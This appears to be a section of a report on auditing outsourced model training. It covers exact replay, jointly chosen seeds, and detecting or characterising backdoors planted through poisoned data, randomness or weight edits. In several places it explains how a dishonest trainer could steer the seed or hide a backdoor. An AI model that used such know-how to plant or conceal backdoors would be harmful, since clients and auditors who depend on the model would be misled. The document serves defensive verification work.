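The seed is unpredictable as long as one side picked its string honestly. The parties should fix the data and code before they learn the seed, because a party that already knew the seed could adapt them to it.

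This is a simple version of the coin-flipping protocol that Goldwasser and colleagues suggest. They also suggest having the client supply the randomness or having the trainer prove it sampled the numbers correctly. Supplying the randomness is easiest for a client that only has to convince itself. A joint procedure is better if other people will rely on the model and don't trust the client either.

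Choi and colleagues calculate the seed from the dataset and a random value, so changing one bit of one example produces a completely different batch order. A trainer therefore can't adjust its data to suit a particular order. They designed this to prevent forged training histories, but it also makes the attack on batch order harder. A trainer that controls the random value could still try many values and keep the one that gives the order it prefers.

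Gensyn chose the fixed seed for Open-1B, the number 42, and all the random choices in the run derive from it. The model uses no dropout, so the seed determines only the initial weights and the data order. Programmers often use 42 as a default, so Gensyn probably didn't search for a favourable seed. The agreed generator also limits what such a search could achieve. A trainer that tries a million seeds can find initial weights with a one-in-a-million property, but properly generated random numbers would almost never contain the kind of pattern that Goldwasser and colleagues hide in their random numbers.

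Even a jointly chosen seed leaves the parties some influence over the randomness. The side that reveals its string last learns the seed first, and might claim to have lost its string if it doesn't like the result. The contract should treat a lost string as a failure by that side and require the trainer to keep the same seed after a crash. If the parties use a rounding log, the trainer can also influence some of the rounding.

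Decisions made during the run must also follow declared rules. Open-1B's training program skipped five steps whenever the gradient became unusually large, which happened twice. Because this rule was part of the declared procedure, an auditor can apply it and skip the same ten steps. If employees had chosen by hand which steps to skip, the auditor could only have copied their choices.

The hardest case is when a client hires the trainer for its expertise. The trainer may then choose the architecture, the learning rate and how to filter the data, and no random procedure can make these choices for it. Goldwasser and colleagues consider this case much harder to handle than pure outsourcing of computation, and leave it to future work.

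### Detecting a departure and finding the backdoor

Donaghy and colleagues claim that exact replay makes it possible "for the first time" to detect backdoors inserted with undisclosed data. The claim is reasonable if "detect" means discovering that the run differed from what the trainer declared. If the trainer used undisclosed examples that changed the weights, a complete replay of the declared run will produce a different hash.

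In 2024, Srivastava and colleagues replayed smaller training jobs exactly on different GPUs to try to catch this kind of tampering, so "for the first time" is too broad. Open-1B extends exact replay to a much larger run and more kinds of hardware.

A mismatch does not show that there is a backdoor, since a defective chip can also cause a mismatch. Even if there is a backdoor, the mismatch does not reveal its trigger. The auditor can identify the step where the results diverged, but the trainer may have deleted the examples it used there. A client with a full replay doesn't need to find the backdoor, because it can discard the delivered weights and use the auditor's. A client that checked only a sample of steps has no clean copy and would have to pay for the rest of the training again.

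The client may still want to know what the backdoor does, for instance if the model has already been in use. Kaneko (2026) proves in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that a defender can in principle find this out for backdoors that enter a model only through the labels of poisoned examples. The attacker's training procedure has to learn the rule that distinguishes triggers from ordinary inputs. A defender who has the model's weights and as many labelled examples as the attacker used can run the same procedure and learn the rule too. Experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters were consistent with this result.

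The defender, however, needs examples labelled as triggers or ordinary inputs, which are hard to get without knowing the trigger. Kaneko treats both finding such examples and detecting that a backdoor exists as separate problems. The proof also does not cover backdoors planted through randomness or by editing the weights. A replay exposes the edits, and a jointly chosen seed addresses the randomness.

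The method Donaghy and colleagues propose lets an auditor be certain which documents a model was trained on, but the auditor would still have to work out what the model learned from them. They acknowledge that the method does not remove biases, but they go too far in saying that it lets an auditor be "absolutely certain which biases may be present".

### What the auditor has to see

An auditor needs a run's inputs to replay it, and how many of them are secret depends on who supplied them. A client that provided the data, starting weights and program can pass them to an auditor itself. A trainer that contributed its own expertise may not want to reveal trade secrets such as its methods or fast GPU code, especially if the auditor is a competitor.

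Some clients never receive the weights. Srivastava and colleagues list OpenAI's fine-tuning service among those that train models for others. Its customers use the finished model through OpenAI's servers, so they can't hash the weights or give an auditor the starting model. Outsiders also can't replay the training of a finished commercial model without the developer's help, whether or not its weights are public. Donaghy and colleagues note that the developers of closed models such as GPT and Claude control all access to them, while the developers of open-weight models such as Qwen and DeepSeek release the weights but disclose their data and methods to varying degrees.

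A client with enough bargaining power can require access in the contract and treat a refusal to share code or data as a failed audit. The client could also accept an auditor bound by a confidentiality agreement, or have the replay run on attested hardware. If the trainer still refuses, the client can reject the model or claim a penalty, but it won't know whether the trainer was hiding a backdoor or protecting a trade secret.
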